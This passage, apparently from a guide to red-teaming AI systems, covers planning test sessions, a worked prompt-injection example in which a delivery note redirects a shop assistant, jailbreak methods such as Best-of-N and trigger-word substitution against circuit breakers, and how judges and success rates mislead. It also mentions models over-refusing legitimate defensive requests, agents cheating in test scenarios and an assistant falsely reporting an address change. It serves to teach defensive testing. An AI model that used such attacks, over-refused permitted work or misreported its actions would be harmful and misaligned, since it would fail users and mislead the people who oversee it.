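Before testing starts, somebody has to decide what the testers may attack, what they are looking for, how long they have, whether they use a toolkit first or last, and who will deal with what they find. In a small company, one person may settle all this in an email. Larger developers run exercises made up of many sessions. In each session, a person or team has a set period to test a stated target with a stated goal.

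### The brief and the time limit

Software testers had a similar arrangement by 2000. In exploratory testing, a tester decides what to try next while using the program, instead of following a list. According to TechWell's *Exploratory Testing Is Now in Session*, project managers often dismissed this as impossible to reproduce, measure or hold anyone accountable for. In *Session-Based Test Management* (2000), Jonathan Bach describes how he and his brother James looked for a way to get orderly reports from testers while leaving them free to investigate surprises.

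HelpMeTest's *Session-Based Test Management (SBTM)* describes dividing testing into sessions, each with a charter that states what to explore and why, and a time limit, typically 60 to 120 minutes without interruptions. The tester takes notes during the session and goes through them with someone afterwards. A manager can count the sessions to measure how much work the testers did, but not how much of the product they covered.

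A red-teamer's brief does the same job as a charter. The time limit suits the work fairly well, since most of the attacks that Inie and colleagues heard about took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. It suits well-defended targets less well. The most successful attack on Anthropic's newer classifier system took 100 hours, or about 67 sessions of 90 minutes. Red-teamers need fuller notes than the Bachs' testers did. When a button crashes a program, the tester can often just write down which button, but a language model may respond differently next time, so the red-teamer has to keep the exact text and the number of tries.

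### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose the lamp shop is about to let its assistant change delivery addresses. The product manager asks for an exercise before the launch. A lead plans it, three testers carry out the attacks, and an engineer who knows the application stays on call. They have two weeks and plan twelve 90-minute sessions, four for each tester.

First, the product manager agrees in writing what the testers may attack. The testers get a copy of the shop with invented customers and orders, but the same filters and tools as the real one. The courier's computers are off limits, because the shop can't give permission to attack them. The results also depend on which version they test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that testing an early model without safeguards shows the underlying risks, but the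 findings may be obsolete by launch. A test after launch includes every safeguard, but by then users already have access.

The scope should include the ordinary software around the model. In one operation described in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's AI Red Team found that an outdated video component could let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a file, without a jailbreak.

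The testers next write a threat model, which states who might cause what harm, to whom and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working backwards. For the shop, the harm is a lamp sent to an address the buyer didn't choose. This can happen if the assistant calls the address tool with the wrong details, so the testers look for anything that could lead to such a call. Microsoft's scheme records the system, the actor, the attack steps, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user. For example, a customer might ask to send one lamp to their mother, and the assistant might change the address on all their open orders.

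The lead then picks a returns clerk, a security tester and a colleague who speaks French. Ahmad and colleagues choose testers to match the risks. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in pictures. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more expertise as models improve, because judging how risky an answer is will take more knowledge.

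The lead writes a brief for the first sessions:

| Part | Lamp shop's brief |
| --- | --- |
| Mission | Find ways to send a lamp to an address the buyer didn't choose. |
| Target | The test copy, through the customer's chat window. |
| Time | 90 minutes, then a 20-minute debrief. |
| Allowed | Invented customers, reviews and delivery notes. |
| Off limits | The live shop, the courier and floods of messages. |
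| Log | Every message and reply, the time, the version, and the reason for each new attempt. |
| Stop early | If anything reaches the live shop, the application changes, or you want to stop. |

The choice of interface affects what testers find. Ahmad and colleagues note that a direct connection to the model lets testers run programs, but that the product's interface is closer to what users experience. OpenAI has also used a platform that shows several responses to a message side by side. The company usually asks testers to record the conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. At the lamp shop, the engineer also adds the tool calls from the application's logs.

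In the first six sessions, each tester follows whatever looks promising. The clerk finds that the assistant will change an address for anyone who gives an order number and a postcode, both of which the shop prints on the parcel label. The security tester writes a second address in a delivery note, and the assistant once treats it as the new destination. The French speaker finds no weaknesses.

In the debrief, the lead learned that the test copy had kept logging the French speaker out and that fixing this took 50 of the 90 minutes. Without this, the lead might have taken the French speaker's short list of failures as evidence that the assistant resists attacks in French. The lead also asks each tester what they would try with another hour, because the answer can become the next brief.

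For the other six sessions, the lead writes narrower briefs, including one for a proper attempt in French. The clerk and the security tester swap attacks, and each repeats the other's from the log. If a log leaves out a step, they find out while the person who wrote it still remembers it. The guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also builds up from tests of individual prompts to tests of the entire LLM system.

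A session ends when its time is up, even if the tester is making progress, because the lead can schedule another. Reaching the goal early is no reason to stop, since the tester can use the remaining time to repeat the attack. Testers also need a rule for doubtful cases. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints a set of instructions from the security company Gray Swan, under which professionals must pause and ask permission if an action seems more likely to cause harm than provide value.

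Finally, the lead hands over the attacks that a second tester has confirmed, with the steps needed to repeat them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. OpenAI first checks whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, it decides whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The lamp shop has to make the same decision about delivery notes, because it never settled whether a note may change an address.

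Once the engineers have fixed the weaknesses, the testers attack again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a break-fix cycle and used several rounds of it on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. They warn that a fix can introduce new risks, which is a good reason to try new attacks in the second round as well as the old ones.

Teams also build automated tests from the attacks. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the red-teamers' own, then used a classifier to check that the system refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them sufficiently. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, describes a similar routine at Microsoft, where examples from weekly exploratory sprints served as seeds for larger measurements.

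### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described them when a draft came out in July. At the lamp shop, they might look like this:

| Phase | At the lamp shop |
| --- | --- |
| Planning and scoping | Agree on the target, the testers and the rules. |
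| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Work out which model the assistant uses, for example from how it refuses. |
| Surface mapping | List every place where text can enter, including delivery notes. |
| Exploitation | Try to redirect a lamp. |
| Persistence and escalation | Check whether the false address is still there for the next order. |
| Post-exploitation and impact | Work out how many orders one attack could redirect. |
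| Evaluation and reporting | Measure how often the attack works and report it to managers and engineers. |
| Post-engagement and remediation | Fix the weakness, and add the attack to the automated suite and the monitoring rules. |

The shop's exercise could easily miss the fifth phase. If testers start every session with a new account, they will record that one lamp was sent to a false address but won't learn that the assistant saved the address for later orders. At least one session should reuse the accounts from an earlier session.

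In the manual, testers map the application before attacking it, whereas the people Inie and colleagues interviewed planned as they attacked. A map helps the lead see which entry points nobody has tried, but it will rarely be complete at the start. The shop's testers would have to add to it as they learned how the assistant treats different fields. For a smaller exercise, OWASP's *AI security testing* gives a shorter sequence, in which testers set objectives, study the system, identify threats, write attack scenarios, carry them out and assess the risks.

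### How the wording of a brief affects results

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples and whether they define harm. The other nine concern the testers' expertise, the target, permitted actions, roles, evaluation, report format, time and resource limits, whether testers work at the same time, and incentives.

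Red-teaming sessions vary widely in length and instructions. Some human testers had 30 minutes and others had two weeks. One brief told people only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Instructions for people often forbid certain actions, whereas instructions for AI attackers commonly tell them to ignore ethical limits, perhaps because the attackers would otherwise refuse the work.

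The researchers then tested whether such differences affect the results, using AI models in place of human testers. They took five real briefs for human testers from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each brief for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version and improved them with PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly revises an attack.

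Five open models received these attacks, making 22,500 in total, of which 20,812 gave usable results. The attacking model and method stayed the same, so only the instructions varied for any one target. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are calculated over all usable attacks.

| Instructions | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower area | 16.1% |
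| Narrower area with one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

The effect of a more detailed brief depended on the type of harm. From the broadest brief to the most specific, the ASR fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Each of the most specific briefs named a single harm, such as reproducing a long passage from a certain novel, so the result partly reflects how well the models resist that one request. A broad brief also lets the attacker choose easier requests, so the ASR may be higher while the weaknesses found are less serious.

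The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because Feffer and colleagues didn't add or remove them. Two of the five original briefs had examples and two had definitions, so each comparison is between two briefs and three others that differ in many ways. When a proprietary frontier model wrote the attacks instead, neither effect was statistically significant in the main test until the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five originals. The evidence on length has a similar problem, because the originals ranged from 73 to 373 words. Length was the strongest predictor for the open models but had no significant effect when the frontier model was the only target.

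Feffer and colleagues also estimate that changing the area of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and that switching between the five open models shifts them by about 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model. But the frontier model differed from the open models much more than they differed from one another, and including it as a sixth target raises the factor for model choice to about 5.7.

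People may also react to a brief differently from models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may cause a model to refuse, which is less likely to be a problem with a human tester. Examples may help a model by giving it a pattern to imitate, but in the study by Yu and colleagues, the people who knew the most jailbreaks wrote the least varied prompts. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't replace research with people. Until that research is done, a lead can give two testers different briefs for the same target and compare what they find.

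The lead should also keep the brief with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. If the lamp shop's brief mentions only addresses and nobody reports a problem with refunds, the shop has learned very little about refunds.

### In-house teams, outside experts and competitions

An in-house team can test confidential products early and retest them after each fix. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. But colleagues tend to think alike. A researcher interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, and so become less creative.

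Outside experts bring knowledge that the staff lack. OpenAI has used them since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and later made an open call for specialists in various fields to join a Red Teaming Network. It has also worked with CAISI to test the security of ChatGPT Agent. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent testers make the results more trustworthy, but the experts in OpenAI's own campaigns are only partly independent, because the company chooses them and decides what they can access. Using outside experts is also expensive, a tester may leak a new jailbreak, and early access can give testers an advantage in their own research or business.

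In an open competition, the organiser sets the targets and rules, and anyone can try. Zou and colleagues described one in 2025, a challenge by Gray Swan and UK AISI in which people attacked AI agents. It is the only exercise listed by Feffer and colleagues that had at least 1,000 testers. Participants worked alone in their own time and competed for prize money. They submitted entries before a deadline, and the organisers reviewed them. The challenge required no particular expertise, though its instructions were written for people who were good at breaking agents. The instructions were 373 words long, the longest of the five briefs in the simulations, and set out five categories of behaviour to elicit, with some examples and specific rules.

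Gray Swan relaunched its competition platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first challenge offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The agents run in simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside testers first attack these environments to see whether an agent could escape. A human participant must direct each agent, and anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour is banned from this and future competitions.

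In the first Arena competition, in September 2024, many people had plenty of time to attack the models. Some models failed within minutes, while the best defended lasted many hours but usually failed within about a day. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The community still has about 15,000 members, but only because the company works hard to keep them engaged. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and certificates, and the best performers can be invited to work on real tests. Some of that work may take place in private arenas, where vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

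A competition is better suited to a widely used model than to the lamp shop's assistant. Participants attack scenarios the organiser built, and they have little reason to study one shop's delivery notes without a prize for it. The cost per tester varies widely in any format. Among the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, KAIST paid participants $38 for a brief session, while security professionals in a Gray Swan study received $2,000 for ten hours.

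### When the organisation resists

A well-planned exercise can still fail if managers don't want to hear the results. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work in technology companies, universities and government projects. Red-teaming often started only after the developers had built the product, and sometimes just before its release, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes and a delay.

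One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. Another team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to it. The managers at first liked the team's invented disaster reports and considered using them for promotion. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

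Red-teamers find such pressure harder to resist when they are outnumbered. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At Microsoft, different people find and fix weaknesses, so each side has a clear job, but several of the interviewees had to do both, which gave them a reason not to look too hard for weaknesses they would have to fix.

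Other organisations test only what regulators check. One interviewee worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to get the system to use them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because it expected regulators to target the least compliant. The results of such exercises can look good even when nobody has tested for any other harm.

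The interviewees were young, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so managers might describe these events differently. The study can't show how common such problems are. The researchers recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make. It would also help to state in the brief who may stop an exercise and for what reasons. With such a brief, the managers of the weather project could still have stopped the attacks, but they would have had to explain which rule the testers had broken.

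### Testers' exposure to disturbing material

Many red-teamers spend their sessions trying to produce violent, sexual or hateful material, and then have to read or watch it to judge whether they succeeded. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm and lower productivity, especially for testers from marginalised groups. Some of the work also involves role-play. Microsoft's testers, for example, have posed as bereaved or suicidal users to see how a chatbot responds.

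OpenAI's paper lists mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent as ways to reduce the harm to testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need a way to disengage when necessary. Neither paper measures how well these steps work. Most companies described in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support, and testers relied on each other or kept quiet.

According to a tester at one company, men had found that checking AI-generated pornography affected their private lives, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This may have solved the managers' staffing problem, but it did not reduce testers' exposure to the material.

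Automation can reduce how much disturbing material people see. However, another interviewee pointed out that someone has to label disturbing examples to train the tools. Someone also has to check their output. Feffer and colleagues used models for every attack in their simulations and still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results. People who check automated results therefore need the same protection as testers. A lead can at least describe the expected material in the brief, ask about it in the debrief, and let anyone end a session without giving a reason.

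## Deciding what counts as a finding and how much was covered

In one of the lamp shop's sessions, the security tester wrote a second address in a delivery note, and the assistant treated it as the new destination. This happened once, and it only becomes a finding when the team has confirmed the weakness, reproduced it and recorded it. The shop also wants to know how many weaknesses the testers probably missed, which can't be determined from a single transcript.

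### From a transcript to a finding

The team needs to define a violation before testing starts. The brief for these sessions mentioned an address the buyer didn't choose, but the shop never decided whether a delivery note may change an address. If the buyer wrote the note, the assistant may have done what the buyer wanted. Testers who decide this after reading the transcripts will be tempted to choose a rule that makes what they found a violation.

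Published tests have this problem too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 "harmful" prompts behind the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and found that one was merely a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The comparison's success rates for this category were above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those rates are weak evidence of how safe the models were.

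Next, a second reviewer reads the rule and the transcript without hearing the tester's explanation. If the reviewer and tester disagree, the rule is probably unclear. They should rewrite it and apply the new version to the earlier transcripts as well.

Someone then replays the attack in new conversations. If the delivery note works in 5 of 20 tries, the team should record that count, not just that the attack works. If it fails all 20 times, the transcript is still worth keeping as a lead, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

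The reviewer also checks that the output is real. The assistant may say it changed the address without having called the tool, so the order record is better evidence than the chat. When the output is text, someone has to check its accuracy. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may answer a dangerous question with made-up instructions.

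A real result may still be of no use to an attacker. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. By this standard, the delivery note adds little for now, because the returns clerk has found that anyone with an order number and a postcode can change the address just by asking. The same note will matter more once the shop fixes that.

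Finally, the tester looks for the smallest set of steps that still works. Suppose the original attack used the note and six messages. The tester removes one message at a time, leaving it out if the attack still works, and ends up with the note and a question about when the lamp will arrive. This shorter version helps the engineer see where to look. But the attack works only about a quarter of the time, so one failure after removing a message is weak evidence that the message was needed. The tester would need 11 failures in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation, since $0.75^{11}$ is about 4%.

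### Scoring the request and the response

Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, companies and public bodies, scores the request and the response separately when it tests whether models help with cyberattacks. According to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), graders score the request before they read the response, because a dangerous answer would make the request look malicious and a harmless one would make it look innocent.

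The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who gets working code only has to find a target, but one who gets an explanation also has to write the code. The two scores together set the severity at P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium).

| Request | Response | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
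| Check the user's own code | A working scanner | P2 |
| Check a target the user names | The same scanner | P0 |
| Attack a named victim | A description of a method | A failure, even without code |
| A legitimate question | A refusal | A failure, for refusing too much |

Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking answers that add up to a working tool count as a tool. They also disregard cover stories and score what the user asks for. Models can be less consistent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one of two requests for identical actions and answered the other because the introduction was different.

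To test for excessive refusals, Scale AI's testers write the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. Excessive refusals matter because most people who ask for security help are defenders. A Scale AI study of 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition found that models tend to refuse authorised defensive tasks whose wording resembles an attack. The lamp shop's assistant could make a similar mistake. If it refused every change of address, it would pass all the tests in the brief but be useless to customers who have moved house.

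In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models, one message per prompt. A language model judged the responses. The worst model, whose weights are public, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, which is at most 18 violations each. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 200, about half of those 18 could be errors. Such errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 44% and 1%, but they could easily change the order of the two best models. Scale also has a commercial interest in results that make testing look necessary.

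### Agreeing on severity

Developers and outsiders often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, they argued over Amazon's report of a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, but still trained a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Willison (2026) quoted a similar assessment that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's conclusion that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

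In early July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. They add up the four scores, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the result but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another known weakness.

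Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale doesn't suit every application. Anthropic excludes attacks that reveal Claude's system prompt, which it publishes anyway, but the ferry company's system prompt contained a discount code.

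*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. A shared scale should help, but reviewers can still disagree about scores, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. A finding should include the reasons for its score, because developers have a reason to rate a jailbreak low and the people who found it have a reason to rate it high.

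### How judges fail

An automated judge can flag failed attacks as successes or miss successful ones. Its precision is the share of flagged responses that are real successes, and its recall is the share of real successes that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human labellers' majority vote on 596 responses. A classifier trained for this task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 responses that people considered harmful, the classifier would report about 117 successes, while the chat models would report about 7 to 80.

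The researchers then added harmless framing around the harmful responses without changing the harmful text. This reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57–100% of cases, depending on the model. A single sentence of refusal at the start caused much of the effect. The same error could occur without anyone deliberately adding framing, because some models refuse at first and then answer anyway, as several of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had noticed.

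An attack can also satisfy the judge without achieving its goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge considers most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000 tries, even if the model refuses every time. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest ASR over goals, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

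In the same study, people labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper prints this as 78%. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of these responses. They would do better on a typical set, because the researchers left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including most of the obvious refusals. But flagged responses are the ones a tester is likely to report. Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

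Human judges need checking too. Most of the labels came from hired labellers who had passed a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments they reviewed. However, the labels record whether the model complied, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful, and it may take a specialist to tell whether they would work.

A lead who uses an automated judge should have a person label a random sample of the responses, including some that the judge passed as safe. The true number of successes is then roughly

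$$\text{flagged responses}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If the judge flags 50 responses with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, about 80 attacks actually succeeded. Correcting for precision alone would give 40, so the shop would count only half of the successful attacks on its assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each system and attack method, because its errors can differ between them.

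### What practitioners do

The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that few people go through all these steps. Only three of the 22 interviewees were industry practitioners, so the study mainly describes academic research.

Most interviewees trusted human judgement more than automated judges, but only eight reported using any human evaluation, mainly because of scale. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Automated judges have drawbacks too, since they cost money, and one lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its tests had to produce harmful content.

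The interviewees combined methods in different ways. One read some of the outputs first and used what they noticed to write instructions for a judge model. Another ran a program, then applied a set of rules, and finally read the results. A third combined keyword matching, their own evaluator, and a published judge called StrongREJECT. They had seen StrongREJECT give the same prompt different scores, and hoped that several evaluators would compensate for each other's errors. The results of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for which StrongREJECT also supplied the flagged responses, suggest that this is only partly true.

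Some cases remained unclear even when a person read the responses. Interviewees weren't sure how to classify an attack that worked once and then failed, or a response that was only partly harmful. Two mentioned a request for Ed Sheeran's lyrics, which might or might not count as a copyright violation. Another was working abroad and had trouble judging prompts about cannabis because the law was different at home. Most had no particular criteria for choosing human evaluators, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. A written definition and a suitable second reviewer would settle some of these cases. Recording the number of tries would deal with the inconsistent attacks.

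One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match their understanding of copyright. This may have improved the test, but its results are no longer directly comparable with those from the full set.

### Which success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they refer to comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one. Doctors would reject this comparison, but red-teaming studies often make a similar one by using different denominators.

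Suppose ten testers each try four goals at the lamp shop and send 50 messages for each goal. Twelve of the 2,000 messages succeed. Four testers get the date of the sale, and one of them also gets a voucher above ten euros. Nobody achieves the other two goals.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that succeeded | 12 of 2,000 | 0.6% |
| Pairs of tester and goal with a success | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
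| Testers who achieved any goal | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Goals that any tester achieved | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Exercises in which any tester achieved any goal | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All five rates are correct. The share of messages shows how much work the attacks took, while the share of goals shows what a group of determined attackers could achieve. The last two rates tend to rise with the number of testers. If each tester independently has a 10% chance of achieving a goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% with three testers and 88% with twenty. A competition with hundreds of participants will therefore usually report a higher rate than a small team, even if the applications are equally safe.

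To compare two exercises, the lead needs similar goals, the same access and number of tries, and judges whose errors are known. Researchers often can't correct a mismatch afterwards unless they logged every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues add that many exercises don't need a success rate, because a single confirmed attack proves a weakness exists.

Some recent public comparisons state the denominator clearly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance of breaking a model's safeguards within one attempt, and the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Readers can compare models on either measure, but they can't meaningfully compare a model's score on one with its score on the other.

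Another option is to estimate what a reliable attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost reflects effort, which a success rate may hide, but it also depends on the attacker's skill and the price of computing.

### Estimating what the testers missed

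Suppose the lamp shop's testers make 60 comparable attempts to get a voucher above ten euros, and all of them fail. The success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

If the true success rate were above 4.9%, 60 attempts in a row would all fail less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is close to 5%. When every attempt fails, three divided by the number of attempts approximates this bound. To get it down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 straight failures, and a shop with thousands of customers may want an even lower bound.

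The bound assumes that the judge misses nothing. If the judge's recall is 0.65, the best among the chat models above, the bound rises to about 7.5%. If recall is 0.06, it rises to 81%, and the 60 failures provide almost no information. The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 60 messages came from six conversations that each got stuck after the first refusal, the testers made only about six attempts, and the bound is 39% even if the judge misses nothing.

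A different estimate uses the successes. Suppose the testers have 40 confirmed successes, and six weaknesses appear only once among them. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed from their wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next success will reveal a new weakness at

$$\frac{\text{weaknesses seen once}}{\text{all successes}}=\frac{6}{40}=15\%.$$

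To see why, suppose we set aside each of the 40 successes in turn and check whether any of the other 39 exposed the same weakness. For six of them, none did, so each of those six, or 15% of the successes, would have revealed a new weakness if it had come last.

The 15% refers to the next success, not the next attempt, and it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. There could be one fairly common weakness or a hundred rare ones, and any of them could be serious. The estimate also depends on how the team groups the successes. If the team counted every wording as a separate weakness, the estimate might rise to 100%.

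Both estimates assume that the next attempt is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, but good testers deliberately change their approach. After 60 failures, a tester will try something unlike any of the previous attacks. The 5% bound may still hold for the average of the attacks already tried, but it doesn't apply to attack 61, or to a malicious attacker who also learns from failures.

Looking for novelty distorts the Good–Turing estimate even more. If testers move on after every success, all 40 successes may show different weaknesses, and the estimate is 100%. If they then replay each one successfully and count the replays, every weakness appears at least twice, and the estimate falls to zero even though the application hasn't changed.

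The lead can reduce the problem by setting aside some attempts for measurement. For the upper bound, testers can draw attacks at random from a fixed collection and send each one in a new conversation. For the Good–Turing estimate, several testers can work without seeing each other's results, and the lead can count each weakness once per tester, leaving out replays. The estimate then describes what another, similar tester would find. Everyone can spend the remaining time exploring, and the lead should keep any successes from that time out of both calculations.

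A list of what the testers tried in the exploratory sessions is more informative than a percentage. The lamp shop's list could show the number of attempts for each goal, entry point and language, including combinations nobody tried. Even a long list will have gaps. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees said of red-teaming data, "You can never say this is representative", because new attacks and risks keep appearing.

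## Human testers compared with automated attacks

In one night, a program can send the lamp shop's assistant more messages than three testers could write in two weeks. The shop therefore needs to know whether people would find anything that a program wouldn't. Three large studies have compared the two. People did better in those from 2024 and October 2025, and automation did better in the one from April 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count successes.

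### Professional red-teamers and six programs

In 2024, Li and colleagues gave professional red-teamers and six automated attacks the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each with a different published defence. The defence called RR is the "circuit breakers" method described earlier. LAT trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its internal processing, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has started to answer.

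Each tester had a chat window and at most 30 minutes per request. If an attack worked only partly, a second tester started over without seeing what the first had tried. A reviewer checked each full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester could try. Most testers had worked on at least three leading models before those models were released.

The programs used their standard settings and had a single turn of conversation. Two of them, including GCG, could read the model's weights, which the testers couldn't. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) as percentages of requests. In the combined figure, a request counts as a success if any of the six programs succeeded on it.

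| Defence | Human testers | Best single program | Six programs combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

Human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. Lenient grading doesn't explain the gap, because attacks of both kinds counted as successes only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both approved them. GPT-4o rejected 6–12% of the human attacks that reviewers had accepted.

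The testers also attacked CYGNET, a closed model, and succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the developers may have used a different system prompt. Still, the testers broke CYGNET more often than RR, although CYGNET had looked safer in the automated results.

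In written comments, testers described learning how each defence behaved. RR, for example, made the model produce gibberish once certain words came up. One tester asked simple questions to identify those words, then started again and gave the model substitute names for them. The six automated attacks, by contrast, used the same settings against every defence.

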